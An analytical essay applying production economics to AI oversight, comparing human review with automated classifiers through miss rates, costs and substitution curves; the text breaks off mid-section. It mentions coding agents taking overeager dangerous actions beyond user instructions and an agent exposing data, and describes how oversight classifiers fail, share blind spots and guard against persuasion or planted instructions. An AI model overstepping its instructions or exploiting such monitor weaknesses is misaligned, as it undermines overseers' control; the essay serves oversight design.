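# How far automated classification can replace human review in overseeing AI outputs

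## What is traded and what is held fixed

Organisations that run AI systems check at least part of what those systems produce, using human review, classifiers or both. In human review, a person decides whether an output or a proposed action is acceptable. A classifier is any automated check that makes the same decision, from a small trained model to a large language model applying a written policy. Economists study a similar choice in factories, where a firm can make the same quantity of goods with more workers and fewer machines, or the other way round. Their vocabulary is useful for asking how many hours of human review an operator can drop after installing a classifier of known quality without letting more harm through.

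### More output than people can read

The question arises because AI systems produce more output than people can review. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying on 28 October 2026 that the company's model interfaces were processing nearly 32 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) a minute, more than four times the figure a year before. That figure covers all tokens processed, not only outputs. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through perhaps 330 tokens, so reading all of this one company's traffic as it arrives would take nearly 100 million people working without a break.

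Software development shows the same strain. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, its developer, in May 2026, and that the typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read all of that code. Human code review "has become a new bottleneck" there, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents in its chat service. Engineers had already missed those bugs, so the result measures what the tool adds to human review, not how well it would perform as a replacement.

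Volume of this kind can make human review nominal without anyone deciding to abolish it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) sets out conditions under which such a rule stops working: reviewers or deployers answer for the errors found, review capacity grows slowly, and an open population of submitters can easily produce more. Review then becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity. The paper's example is the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. Trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. One month's filings are weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

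### The two inputs

The human input is reviewer hours at a given skill level, since an hour from someone who can only sort alerts is worth less than an hour from someone who can settle them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose AI agents sign up new clients. When a monitor flags a possible compliance violation, a person who knows the field still has to determine whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. Recorded hours may also involve very little review. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe systems that include people only to meet a formal requirement, with no provision for their independent judgement, and a reviewer who approves nearly everything raises costs without improving oversight.

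The other input is a classifier of a given accuracy and running cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives unusually complete figures. The company's first classifiers of this type, which screen Claude's inputs and outputs for content such as help with weapons, added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. Their successor adds about 1% and, over a month of real traffic, refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Most of the saving comes from working in two stages. A probe of the model's internal activations, which takes very little computing, screens all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that needs more. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports a fortieth of the computing cost of its baseline, a single classifier that reads each response in its full conversational context. These are the developer's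 own measurements, but they show that redesign can cut the cost of automated checking more than twentyfold, while no one expects reviewers' wages to fall that much.

### Four rates and a worked example

Coverage is the share of all outputs that a check examines. Recall is the share of examined harmful outputs that the check catches, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the check flags. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are harmful, and it does not depend on whether or how outputs are checked.

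The share of harm a reviewer catches depends on both coverage and recall. A reviewer with 95% recall who reads a tenth of the outputs catches 9.5% of the harm. An operator can measure coverage without knowing which outputs are harmful, but measuring recall, the false-alarm rate and the base rate requires ground-truth labels, the judgements treated as correct when counting errors. These labels are usually careful human decisions, but *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, acknowledges that some of the human labels in its own experiment may be wrong. To learn what a classifier has missed, an operator also needs an audit sample, a set of outputs drawn at random for human review regardless of how the classifier labelled them.

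Suppose a service produces 100,000 outputs a day, 1% of them harmful, and its operator will accept missing at most 10% of the harmful ones. The checks must then catch at least 900 of the 1,000 harmful outputs each day. If a reviewer needs two minutes per output, reading all 100,000 takes about 3,333 hours a day, or about 556 people each reading for six hours.

Now the operator runs a classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate over everything. It catches 800 of the harmful outputs and misses 200, twice the allowance. It also flags 990 of the 99,000 acceptable outputs, so most of its flags are wrong despite the low false-alarm rate. If the base rate drops to 0.1% and the classifier stays the same, correct flags fall to 80 and wrong ones rise to 999.

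| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs a day | 1,000 | 100 |
| Right flags | 800 | 80 |
| Wrong flags | 990 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 45% | 7% |
| Reviewer minutes per harmful output caught | 4.5 | 27 |
| Accuracy (share of all outputs labelled correctly) | 98.8% | 99.0% |

The accuracy figures in the bottom row can mislead. Accuracy rises slightly even as the flags become nearly worthless, because nearly all the outputs are acceptable. A check that approved every output would catch nothing, yet it would be more accurate than the classifier at both base rates, scoring 99% at the higher one and 99.9% at the lower.

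### What "the same oversight" has to name

An operator who claims that a classifier gives the same oversight as the reviewers it replaced has to specify what unit is checked, how severe the harms are, and how much delay and how many false alarms are tolerable, because an accuracy figure gives none of this information.

The unit being judged may be a single output, an action or a whole session. Suppose the 100,000 outputs come in 5,000 sessions of twenty. The 1,000 harmful ones might fall in as few as 50 sessions or as many as 1,000, so the base rate by session could be anything from 1% to 20%, and "at most 10% missed" could allow 5 missed sessions or 100. The choice of unit also changes what a check can detect, because an output can look innocent alone and harmful beside the question that prompted it. When Anthropic replaced separate input and output classifiers with one that judged the two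 together, human testers' successful attempts to get round the safeguards fell by more than half, and computing went up by 50%. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* stresses that an agent's real-time actions directly cause incidents. For example, a reviewer can read a description of a bank transfer later without any money having moved, but not if the agent has already made the transfer.

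The specification should include the permitted delay, because recall doesn't measure how quickly failures are caught. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Measured by recall alone, that counts as a success. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which acts before or during operation, from oversight, which often detects failures afterwards, and they point out that some automated systems run too fast for a person to intervene. They are also sceptical about live human oversight of AI-written code changes in complex systems, because even the developers often do not understand the effects. If the permitted delay is one second, adding reviewers cannot replace an automatic check, but if it is a day, either people or classifiers could do the work.

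A recall figure doesn't show how severe the missed outputs are. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 harmful outputs are grave and the rest are minor. A classifier that catches 800 has 80% recall whether it catches all 50 of the grave ones or none of them. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) compared an AI reviewer's comments with those of human reviewers on 20 computer-architecture papers and found that the AI's recall was higher for major concerns than for minor ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but reviewing research papers is very different from screening for misuse, where the worst outputs may come from the people trying hardest to disguise them. It is safer to set a separate miss limit for each grade of harm.

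Any check can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, including the acceptable outputs. In a milder form of this, the AI reviewer in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* tended to raise more false alarms on papers where it recovered more of the human comments. A comparison at unequal false-alarm rates is therefore weak evidence of which check is better. At the rates Anthropic reports, its older classifier would wrongly refuse about 376 of the example's 99,000 acceptable outputs a day and its newer one about 50, compared with 990 for the classifier in the table. How much a false alarm matters depends on whether a flag leads to a refusal for the user or takes two minutes of a reviewer's time.

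### Two ways to combine the checks

In an either-can-stop arrangement, the system blocks an output if either the classifier or the reviewer flags it. Harmful outputs get through only if both miss them, but a false alarm from either one blocks an acceptable output. In a flag-then-review arrangement, the reviewer sees only what the classifier flags, and the system blocks an output only if the reviewer agrees. The reviewer can release acceptable outputs that were wrongly flagged but cannot catch harmful ones that the classifier passed.

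In the example, flag-then-review cuts the number of reviewers from 556 to ten, who spend about 60 hours a day in total reading 1,790 flagged outputs. However, 200 harmful outputs still get through even if the reviewers never err, because the classifier doesn't flag them. If reviewers also wrongly clear 5% of the harmful outputs they see, the total rises to 240. Hiring more reviewers can't bring the total below 200. *Beyond accuracy* makes the general point that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, not only on appointing competent reviewers, though the study did not test how well reviewers performed.

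Either-can-stop can meet the limit with the same classifier, but reviewers must find 100 of the 200 harmful outputs among the 98,210 that the classifier did not flag. If they pick at random and never err, they have to read half of the unflagged outputs, which is 49,105 outputs or about 1,640 hours of review a day. The 990 wrongly flagged outputs stay blocked, since a flag from the classifier is enough to block an output.

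### Isoquants and the rate of exchange

An isoquant is the set of all combinations of two inputs that give the same result, here the same miss rate. In the example, with infallible reviewers reading at random under either-can-stop, the combinations that miss 10% of harmful outputs include these three: no classifier and 90,000 readings a day, a classifier with 80% recall and 49,105 readings a day, and a classifier with 90% recall and no readings.

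The marginal rate of technical substitution, or rate of exchange for short, is how much of one input the operator can give up for a little more of the other without changing the result. It varies along this curve. Each percentage point of recall saves about 510 readings on average over the first 80 points, and about 4,900 over the last ten. A classifier that catches 80% of the harm therefore replaces only about 45% of the reading. These figures don't include the cost of building the classifier, and the last ten points of recall may cost more than the first 80.

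The elasticity of substitution measures how much the mix of inputs changes when their relative price changes and the result stays fixed. Perfect substitutes are at one extreme, where one input can always replace the other at the same rate. If a classifier and a person are equally good at spotting credit-card numbers, the operator can divide the outputs between them in any proportion and should give all the work to whichever is cheaper. A small change in price can then move all the work from one to the other.

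At the other extreme, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, and elasticity is zero. Flag-then-review with a given classifier comes close to this. Reviewing its 1,790 flags takes 60 hours, and reviewers would have nothing to read in a 61st. With only 30 hours, they would leave half the flags unread, and those outputs would go through because blocking requires a person's agreement. A large drop in the computing needed to run the classifier, like the one Anthropic reports, would not reduce the hours of review needed.

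Most real mixes probably fall in between. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) plots how a classifier's results improve as people review more of its uncertain cases. In its simulations, the gains flatten beyond a moderate load, which suggests that later hours of review can be cut with little loss but the first hours are hard to replace. The paper measures results by F1 score, a single number that combines recall with the share of flags that are right. F1 can hold steady while recall falls if the flags become more reliable, so an operator with a fixed limit on misses would have to plot misses separately before using the results to justify cutting hours.

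## Calculating the rate of exchange between review and classification

So far, reviewers in the worked example have caught every harmful output they read, so reading 90,000 outputs a day could replace the classifier. Suppose instead that they catch 80%. The service still produces 100,000 outputs a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and its operator will still accept missing at most 10% of the harmful ones, or 100. Reviewers would miss 200 even if they read every output, so the operator also needs a classifier.

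### Either-can-stop with fallible reviewers

Let t be the classifier's recall, c the review coverage and h the reviewers' recall. The classifier examines every output and misses a share 1 − t of the harmful ones. Reviewers read a share c of all outputs, picked at random, and catch a share h of the harm they read. On their own they would catch ch of the harmful outputs and miss 1 − ch. Under either-can-stop, if the two checks' errors are independent, their miss rates multiply:

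miss rate = (1 − t)(1 − ch)

A classifier with 80% recall misses 200 of every 1,000 harmful outputs. If reviewers read half of all outputs, they see about 100 of those 200 and catch 80, so 120 get through. The formula gives the same result, 0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 12%. This assumes independence, meaning that reviewers find the classifier's misses as easy to spot as any other harmful output. If the classifier and the reviewers tend to miss the same outputs, more than 120 get through.

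To hold the miss rate at a limit m, the operator solves for coverage:

c = (1 − m/(1 − t)) / h

With m at 10% and h at 80%, this gives the following combinations. The last column shows the rate of exchange, which is how many percentage points coverage can fall for each one-point increase in recall.

| Classifier recall | Review coverage needed | Reviews a day | Rate of exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
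| 50% | 100% | 100,000 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 75% | 75,000 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 62.5% | 62,500 | 3.1 |
| 85% | 41.7% | 41,667 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 0% | 0 | 12.5 |

The curve stops at a classifier recall of 50% because reviewers who read every output still miss a fifth of the harm, and the classifier has to catch at least half of what they miss. With a weaker classifier, reading every output once does not meet the limit. An operator with no classifier could meet it by giving 62.5% of the outputs a second reading, if the second reader's errors are independent of the first reader's, but that takes 162,500 readings a day.

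These counts slightly overstate the work, because reviewers draw from all outputs, including those the classifier has already flagged. At 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier flags only 1,790 of the 100,000 outputs, so skipping them would reduce the number of readings by less than 2%.

The limit matters far more. If the operator will accept missing only 5%, a classifier with 85% recall needs 83.3% review coverage instead of 41.7%, and a classifier with less than 75% recall can't meet the limit even with full review. An operator who sets a stricter limit for grave harms than for minor ones therefore has a separate curve for each, and the same classifier may replace most of the review for minor harms but almost none for grave ones.

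### Why the rate of exchange rises

The rate of exchange comes from comparing two small changes. Raising recall by dt cuts the miss rate by (1 − ch)dt. Lowering coverage by dc raises the miss rate by (1 − t)h dc. The miss rate stays the same when these are equal, so:

rate of exchange = dc/dt = (1 − ch) / ((1 − t)h)

At 50% recall, one more percentage point of recall reduces review coverage by half a point, or about 500 reviews a day. The same gain saves about 3,100 reviews a day at 80% recall and about 12,500 just short of 90%.

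Each point of recall replaces more reviews as recall rises. One point means the classifier catches ten more of the 1,000 harmful outputs. At 50% recall, reviewers read everything and would have caught eight of those ten anyway, so the gain is two. Each review has a 0.4% chance of finding an output the classifier missed, so finding two more through review would take 500 reviews. Near 90% recall, reviewers read almost nothing, so the gain is all ten. Each review now has only a 0.08% chance of finding a missed output, so finding ten more would take 12,500 reviews.

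An operator can calculate the rate of exchange without knowing the base rate of harm, because the base rate cancels out. If only 100 outputs a day were harmful, the gain from better recall and the chance of finding a harmful output would both fall to a tenth of their previous values, so the rate would not change. The operator still needs ground-truth labels to measure t and h.

A steep rate of exchange also magnifies the effect of errors in measuring recall. Suppose the operator believes that the classifier has 90% recall and stops all review, but its recall is actually 89%. The operator would then need 11,364 reviews a day to get back within the limit, or about 63 people reading for six hours each. At 50% recall, an error of one point changes the requirement by only about 500 reviews a day. So the higher a classifier's recall, the more precisely the operator has to know it before cutting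 review.

In a textbook isoquant, the rate of exchange falls as a factory adds machines. Each new machine replaces fewer workers than the last, because the remaining workers do the jobs that machines do worst. Reviewers who read at random don't specialize this way. They sample from the same outputs the classifier checks, so a better classifier leaves fewer problems for them to find.

A mix of review and classification is cheapest when the rate of exchange falls as recall increases, but one of the extremes is cheapest when the rate rises. As an example of a rising rate, suppose that a review costs $1 and each percentage point of recall costs $2,500 a day. A classifier with 50% recall and full review costs $225,000 a day, the same as a classifier with 90% recall and no review. Any option in between costs more, such as $262,500 at either 75% or 80% recall. If recall becomes slightly cheaper,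 the cheapest option is to drop review entirely. If it becomes slightly more expensive, the cheapest option is to review everything and use the weakest classifier that meets the limit.

### When reviewers see only the flags

Under flag-then-review, the checks catch a harmful output only if the classifier flags it and the reviewer agrees, so the detection rate is t × h. With both at 80%, the checks catch 640 of the 1,000 harmful outputs and miss 360. A perfect classifier would raise the number caught only to 800, because reviewers would still release a fifth of the harmful outputs it flagged. The detection rate can't exceed the recall of either check. To miss no more than 10%, the two checks need about 95% recall each.

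If reviewers read only a share r of the flags, the detection rate is t × r × h, where t is the classifier's recall and h is the reviewers' recall. Once r reaches 100%, hiring more reviewers no longer helps, and the operator has to improve their judgement instead. A one-point drop in t can still be offset by raising h by about h/t points, which is close to one point in the narrow range that meets the 10% limit.

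Removing the reviewers from this arrangement and blocking everything the classifier flags would lower the miss rate from 36% to 20%. Reviewers release up to 990 acceptable outputs a day, but they also release 160 harmful ones by mistake. An operator mainly concerned with stopping harmful outputs may therefore be paying for review that lets more of them through.

When either a reviewer or the classifier can block an output, their false alarms add up. If reviewers wrongly object to 2% of the acceptable outputs they read and every classifier has a 1% false-alarm rate, full review combined with the 50%-recall classifier blocks about 2,950 acceptable outputs a day, while the 90%-recall classifier alone blocks 990. Moving along the curve therefore changes the number of false alarms, even though the number of misses stays the same.

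The arrangement also determines whether a better classifier reduces the need for reviewers. Under either-can-stop it does, because raising recall from 80% to 90% halves the chance that a review finds anything, which makes classification and review substitutes. Under flag-then-review it does not, because the same improvement gives reviewers 100 more harmful outputs to confirm and raises the time needed to read the flags from 60 hours to 63. Economists call such inputs complements, because more of one makes the other more productive.

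### The constant-elasticity function

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, write it as:

Q = F · (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(ν/ρ)

Q is output, and K and L are the quantities of the two inputs (capital and labour in the classic case). F is overall productivity, α is the weight on K, and ν determines whether doubling both inputs doubles output. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution.

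As σ grows without limit, ρ approaches 1 and the inputs become perfect substitutes. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs, each raised to a fixed power. A firm then spends a constant share of its budget on each input, whatever their prices. As σ falls to zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. A mandatory human sign-off has this effect, since 100,000 outputs need 100,000 signatures however good the classifier is.

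CES describes either-can-stop poorly except close to a single mix, because the rate of exchange along a CES isoquant falls or stays constant, while under either-can-stop it rises. Suppose an operator fits two CES functions to the mix at 80% recall, so that both have the right coverage and rate of exchange there, and then uses them to predict the coverage needed at other recall levels.

| Classifier recall | True coverage | Perfect substitutes | Cobb-Douglas |
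|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 78% | 81% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 85% | 42% | 47% | 49% |
| 90% | 0% | 31% | 39% |

The errors are tolerable five points away. Ten points away, the fitted functions give a requirement of 31,000 or 39,000 reviews a day when the operator needs none. At 50% recall, they give a required coverage above 100%, which is impossible.

The choice of units causes part of the trouble. Independent checks are perfect substitutes when their effect is measured in halvings of the miss rate instead of points of recall. Reducing the miss rate from 100% (no checks) to 10% takes about 3.3 halvings, and either check can provide any of them. A classifier with 80% recall provides 2.3, leaving one for review, while a classifier with 90% recall provides all 3.3. The elasticity of substitution is therefore infinite when measured in halvings and not even positive when measured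 in points of recall, so an operator can't interpret an elasticity quoted without its units.

Li and colleagues rejected a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function for the related problem of modelling how training data, training steps and model size combine to produce a model's accuracy. They found the constant elasticity too restrictive to fit how performance is known to improve as these inputs grow.

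### Adding prices

We can find the cheapest mix of review and classification on the curve by assigning a price to each. At the invented prices used here, a two-minute review costs $1, or $30 an hour, and classifiers with higher recall cost more.

| Classifier recall | Classifier cost a day | Review cost a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,000 | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| 75% | $5,000 | $75,000 | $80,000 |
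| 80% | $8,000 | $62,500 | $70,500 |
| 85% | $15,000 | $41,667 | $56,667 |
| 90% | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |

The cheapest mix is 85% recall with 41,667 reviews a day, at a daily cost of about $56,700. Raising recall to 90% would remove the need for review, which takes more than 200 reviewers. This would save $41,667 a day but add $45,000 in classifier costs, so the operator would spend about $3,300 more a day. If the 90% classifier cost $50,000 a day instead of $60,000, dropping review altogether would be cheaper.

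The same switch happens if reviews cost slightly more. The mix at 85% recall is cheapest when a review costs between about $0.34 and $1.08. Above $1.08, it is cheaper to buy the best classifier and stop reviewing. The classifier alone is also cheaper if reviewers' recall is below about 74%, because they then have to read so much. This assumes that their recall stays constant as the mix changes, but it may change once they see fewer harmful outputs.

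Real prices are hard to find. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of an AI agent that handles a customer-service task at a bank, and token charges at 20 to 25%. For onboarding new customers, it estimates that risk and functional experts will review 10 to 20% of the agent's runs. If both sets of figures described the same agent, each review would cost between 14 and 38 times as much as the tokens for a run. These are a consultancy's estimates with no published method, and the token charges cover the agent's own work, not a classifier that checks it.

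McKinsey advises companies to look for savings in oversight before tokens, by redesigning workflows so that fewer cases need a person and reviews are simpler. Oversight is a sensible place to look, but a large share of the cost is weak evidence that much can be saved. In the worked example, review makes up 74% of the cost of the cheapest mix, yet removing it would raise the total cost.

### How fast the cost of accuracy rises

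At the invented prices, a mixture of review and classification is cheapest, despite the tendency towards extremes, because the last few points of recall are so expensive. If a classifier's cost follows a power law, each halving of its misses multiplies its cost by the same factor, and a mixture can be cheapest only if that factor is greater than two. In the example, halving the misses from 20% to 10% multiplies the classifier's cost by 7.5.

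Li and colleagues offer evidence that accuracy gets steeply more expensive. They fine-tuned an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of task complexity, amount of training data and model size, and found diminishing returns. They then combined the cost curve with wage data, a survey of 3,778 people who knew the occupations concerned, and estimates of the complexity of 420 visual tasks. They assume that the AI system removes some of the uncertainty about the right answer and that a person resolves the rest, taking time proportional to the uncertainty that remains. Under these assumptions, a firm keeps paying for more accuracy until the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves, which is often well before the person becomes unnecessary.

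For a single firm, they estimate that automation would be cost-effective for about 11% of the wages spent on tasks that computer vision could affect, and that most of the savings would come from partial automation. They see partial automation as a lasting arrangement rather than just a stage on the way to full automation.

That conclusion applies only partly to oversight. Because task-level output is hard to measure, the paper assumes that people and AI are perfect substitutes within the part of each task that AI can do. In its model, labour savings keep pace with the reduction in uncertainty. Under either-can-stop with random reading, by contrast, each further point of recall saves more review than the last, so the cost of accuracy has to rise faster to make the operator stop short. The paper's measurements also come from image recognition, and the cost of better recall may follow a different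 pattern for harmful text or risky agent actions.

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, start from a nearly opposite premise, that the cost of AI capability grows no faster than the cost of human skill. They call this a modelling assumption, not a universal empirical claim. From it they derive a risk-adjusted threshold beyond which an organisation should replace a person with AI, and they find that the transition can be abrupt. A mix of people and AI can persist in their model because the two carry different risks. Much of the disagreement between the two papers is therefore about how quickly capability gets more expensive, which an operator can investigate for its own classifier by estimating the cost of halving its misses again.

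Traffic volume can determine the best choice whichever premise is right. Suppose the classifier costs in the example were fixed. With ten times the traffic, review alongside the classifier with 85% recall would cost $416,667 a day, and the $60,000 classifier would be the obvious choice. With a tenth of the traffic, the cheapest option would be the $1,000 classifier with full review, at $11,000. The cost of running a real classifier rises with traffic, but the cost of building it doesn't. Li and colleagues find the same effect when many firms share a system developed by one provider. Sharing the system makes more tasks worth automating and increases the portion of each task that AI takes over.

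A cheaper design has a similar effect. If every classifier in the example cost 95% less, roughly the saving in computing that Anthropic reports for its redesign, the classifier with 90% recall would cost $3,000 a day. At $1 per review, no amount of human review could compete with it on cost.

### When human checking is the scarce input

All of this assumes that an operator can buy any number of reviews at a constant price. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which it can't. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result depends on people's time and experience, which grow slowly. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and checking rather than intelligence limits useful output.

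The model divides work by whether anyone can measure its results. In measurable work, people and AI agents are perfect substitutes, but agents' work adds to useful output only to the extent that people can affordably verify it. Everything that still resists measurement needs human steering and checking, which the authors represent as hours multiplied by experience. The two kinds of capacity combine in a Cobb-Douglas function:

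effective labour = (human steering and checking)^(1−α) × (measurable work)^α

If α were 0.5, an operator who halved the human input would need twice as much measurable work to keep output the same. Without any human input, the operator would produce nothing, however many agents were running. As AI makes measurable work abundant, each hour of human checking becomes more valuable.

That last result depends on the choice of function. Catalini and colleagues say they chose Cobb-Douglas as a tractable baseline and that a more general CES function would allow other degrees of complementarity. The paper is theoretical and does not fit the function to data. Its result resembles flag-then-review, where a better classifier makes reviewers more productive. Under either-can-stop, by contrast, each review finds less as the classifier improves.

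The model also does not show how much current review a classifier could take over. Once a check can be measured, as when software passes or fails an automated test, the model counts it as measurable work, which is not scarce. A classifier that works well therefore moves part of the reviewers' job out of the scarce category. The theory helps explain why the remaining work may get more expensive, but an operator still has to measure how much remains.

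The paper's formula for the cost of verification is more directly useful. It multiplies the checker's wage by the time it takes for an output to prove good or bad, and divides by the checker's experience. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, reveals some errors within milliseconds, but the outcome of an investment may not be known for years, and someone has to answer for it in the meantime. The $1 in the example pays for two minutes of reading but not for that responsibility. That is a plausible price for checking a chatbot's reply that a reader can judge just by reading it, but far too low for checking a business plan.

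More experienced reviewers don't necessarily make checking cheaper. Catalini and colleagues consider the case where wages rise faster with experience than reviewing speed does. Suppose that doubling a reviewer's experience halves the reading time but multiplies the wage by 2.8. Each review then costs $1.40. Even if the reviewers' recall also rose from 80% to 95%, using them beside the classifier with 85% recall would cost about $64,100 a day, and the operator would save money by switching to the 90% classifier and reviewing nothing. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire expert checkers mainly where strict liability or regulation makes failure expensive for the firm itself. Elsewhere they expect firms to deploy systems without expert oversight, and even firms that hire experts will have to check only a sample of outputs.

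Firms can also use AI to check outputs. The model then sets the cost of verification at the human cost or the computing cost, whichever is lower, and the computing cost keeps falling. Catalini and colleagues warn that measured oversight can look healthy while actual quality declines, because an AI checker may share blind spots with the system it checks. They include a large penalty for these shared errors but do not estimate it, so operators have a reason to test for such errors but no figure to use in the miss-rate formula.

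MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology". The paper itself, however, accepts that better monitoring tools could shorten the wait to find out whether an output was right, and that simulated practice could build experience. Either would lower the cost of review and, in the worked example, justify keeping more of it.

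People can also have too much AI output to check. Montes de Oca (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity*, models a company that splits a monthly budget between AI tokens and engineers, who must review what the AI writes. Output follows a Cobb-Douglas function multiplied by an overload term, which shrinks as tokens per engineer increase. With the paper's illustrative values, output peaks at 50 million tokens per engineer a month. Doubling that to 100 million without hiring anyone would reduce total output by about 12%, because engineers would spend so much time checking. CES functions have no such peak, since adding more of an input never reduces output.

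Below the peak, engineers and tokens are complements, because a larger team can check and use more AI output. But token use varies unpredictably from month to month, so a company that wants to avoid overspending has to hold a reserve, which grows with the number of engineers. Montes de Oca finds that when each engineer's use becomes more erratic, the best response is to employ fewer engineers and give each more tokens. The inputs then behave as substitutes in the budget even though they are complements in production. The result reverses if the variation grows in proportion to average use, and the paper has no data on which case is more common. A manager who sees a company cutting staff while buying more AI therefore can't infer that the AI has replaced the staff's judgement, since an unpredictable bill could produce the same pattern.

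Cutting review can also make it harder to bring back. Catalini and colleagues treat experience as a stock that decays over time and is replenished by routine work and deliberate practice. If AI takes over the routine work and no other training replaces it, the stock settles at a lower level and every later check costs more. An operator that goes from 41,667 reviews a day to none saves the wages immediately. But if the classifier's recall later turns out to be 89%, the operator will need 63 practised reviewers and may have to train them first.

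## Measuring what a classifier catches and where it fails

The calculations so far treat a classifier's recall as known. In practice, an operator has to measure it, and the result depends on how strictly the classifier is set and which cases are in the test.

### Setting the threshold

Most classifiers give each output a score, such as an estimated probability that it is harmful, and flag everything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful outputs but also flags more acceptable ones. Suppose the operator in the worked example lowers the threshold, which raises the classifier's recall from 80% to 90% and its false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%. The classifier now catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful outputs a day instead of 800, which meets the limit of 100 misses. But wrong flags rise from 990 to 4,950 a day, about 40 more for each additional harmful output caught.

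Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for deciding when that is worthwhile. They built OpenAI's automated code reviewer, and they value each of its findings as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Each of the 4,060 extra flags in the example has about a 2.5% chance of being right. If checking a flag costs $1 and a false alarm has no other cost, the lower threshold pays only if stopping a harmful output saves more than about $41. OpenAI's team gave up some recall to reduce false alarms, because developers bypass a reviewer that raises too many. An operator with a fixed limit on misses must accept the false alarms that come with the required recall.

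Better instructions can help a classifier catch more violations while interrupting fewer harmless actions. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 22 hosted decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, on synthetic actions by coding agents. One of them, Jev 1.14, caught 89.3% of rule violations when each policy rule was a one-sentence definition. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules raised this to 98.2% at the same threshold and cut the share of harmless actions interrupted from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno's company sells such a tool, and the absolute rates may not carry over from synthetic cases. But the direction of the gain is well supported, because the added examples raised the share of violations caught by all 23 models compared, including two general-purpose language models.

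Before the improvement, Jev's false-alarm rate for any single rule was only 2.5%, but Jev interrupted nearly a third of harmless actions because it checked each one against 23 rules. An operator who keeps adding rules therefore has to measure false alarms per action.

### A fast stage followed by a slow one

Many systems, including Anthropic's redesigned safety classifiers, run a cheap check before a slower, more expensive one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the approach to object-detection software from 2001, in which a first layer that needed little computation rejected most candidates. If the first stage settles a share *a* of the cases, the average cost per case is the first stage's cost plus (1 − *a*) times the second's. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains that adding the first stage saves money only if *a* exceeds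 the ratio of its cost to the second stage's. For example, a first stage that costs a tenth as much as the second saves money only if it settles more than a tenth of the cases.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands and edits files on a user's computer. It used to ask for approval before doing so, and users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes auto mode, in which a classifier decides in the user's place. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November.

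The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes the results of earlier actions, such as the text of web pages, because they may contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed more unauthorised actions when it also received the explanations and results. It missed the fewest when it received only the actions, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for.

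Both stages use the same model and nearly the same prompt. The first stage gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Actions it allows go ahead. If it flags one, the second stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to a person.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. Anthropic measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude tried to do something dangerous that went beyond the user's instructions. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of these, and the two stages together missed 17%.

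The second stage can only withdraw flags, so it can reduce false alarms but never misses. It withdrew about 95% of the wrong flags and 11% of the right ones. A reviewer under flag-then-review has the same effect. Applied to the worked example, Anthropic's rates give these daily figures:

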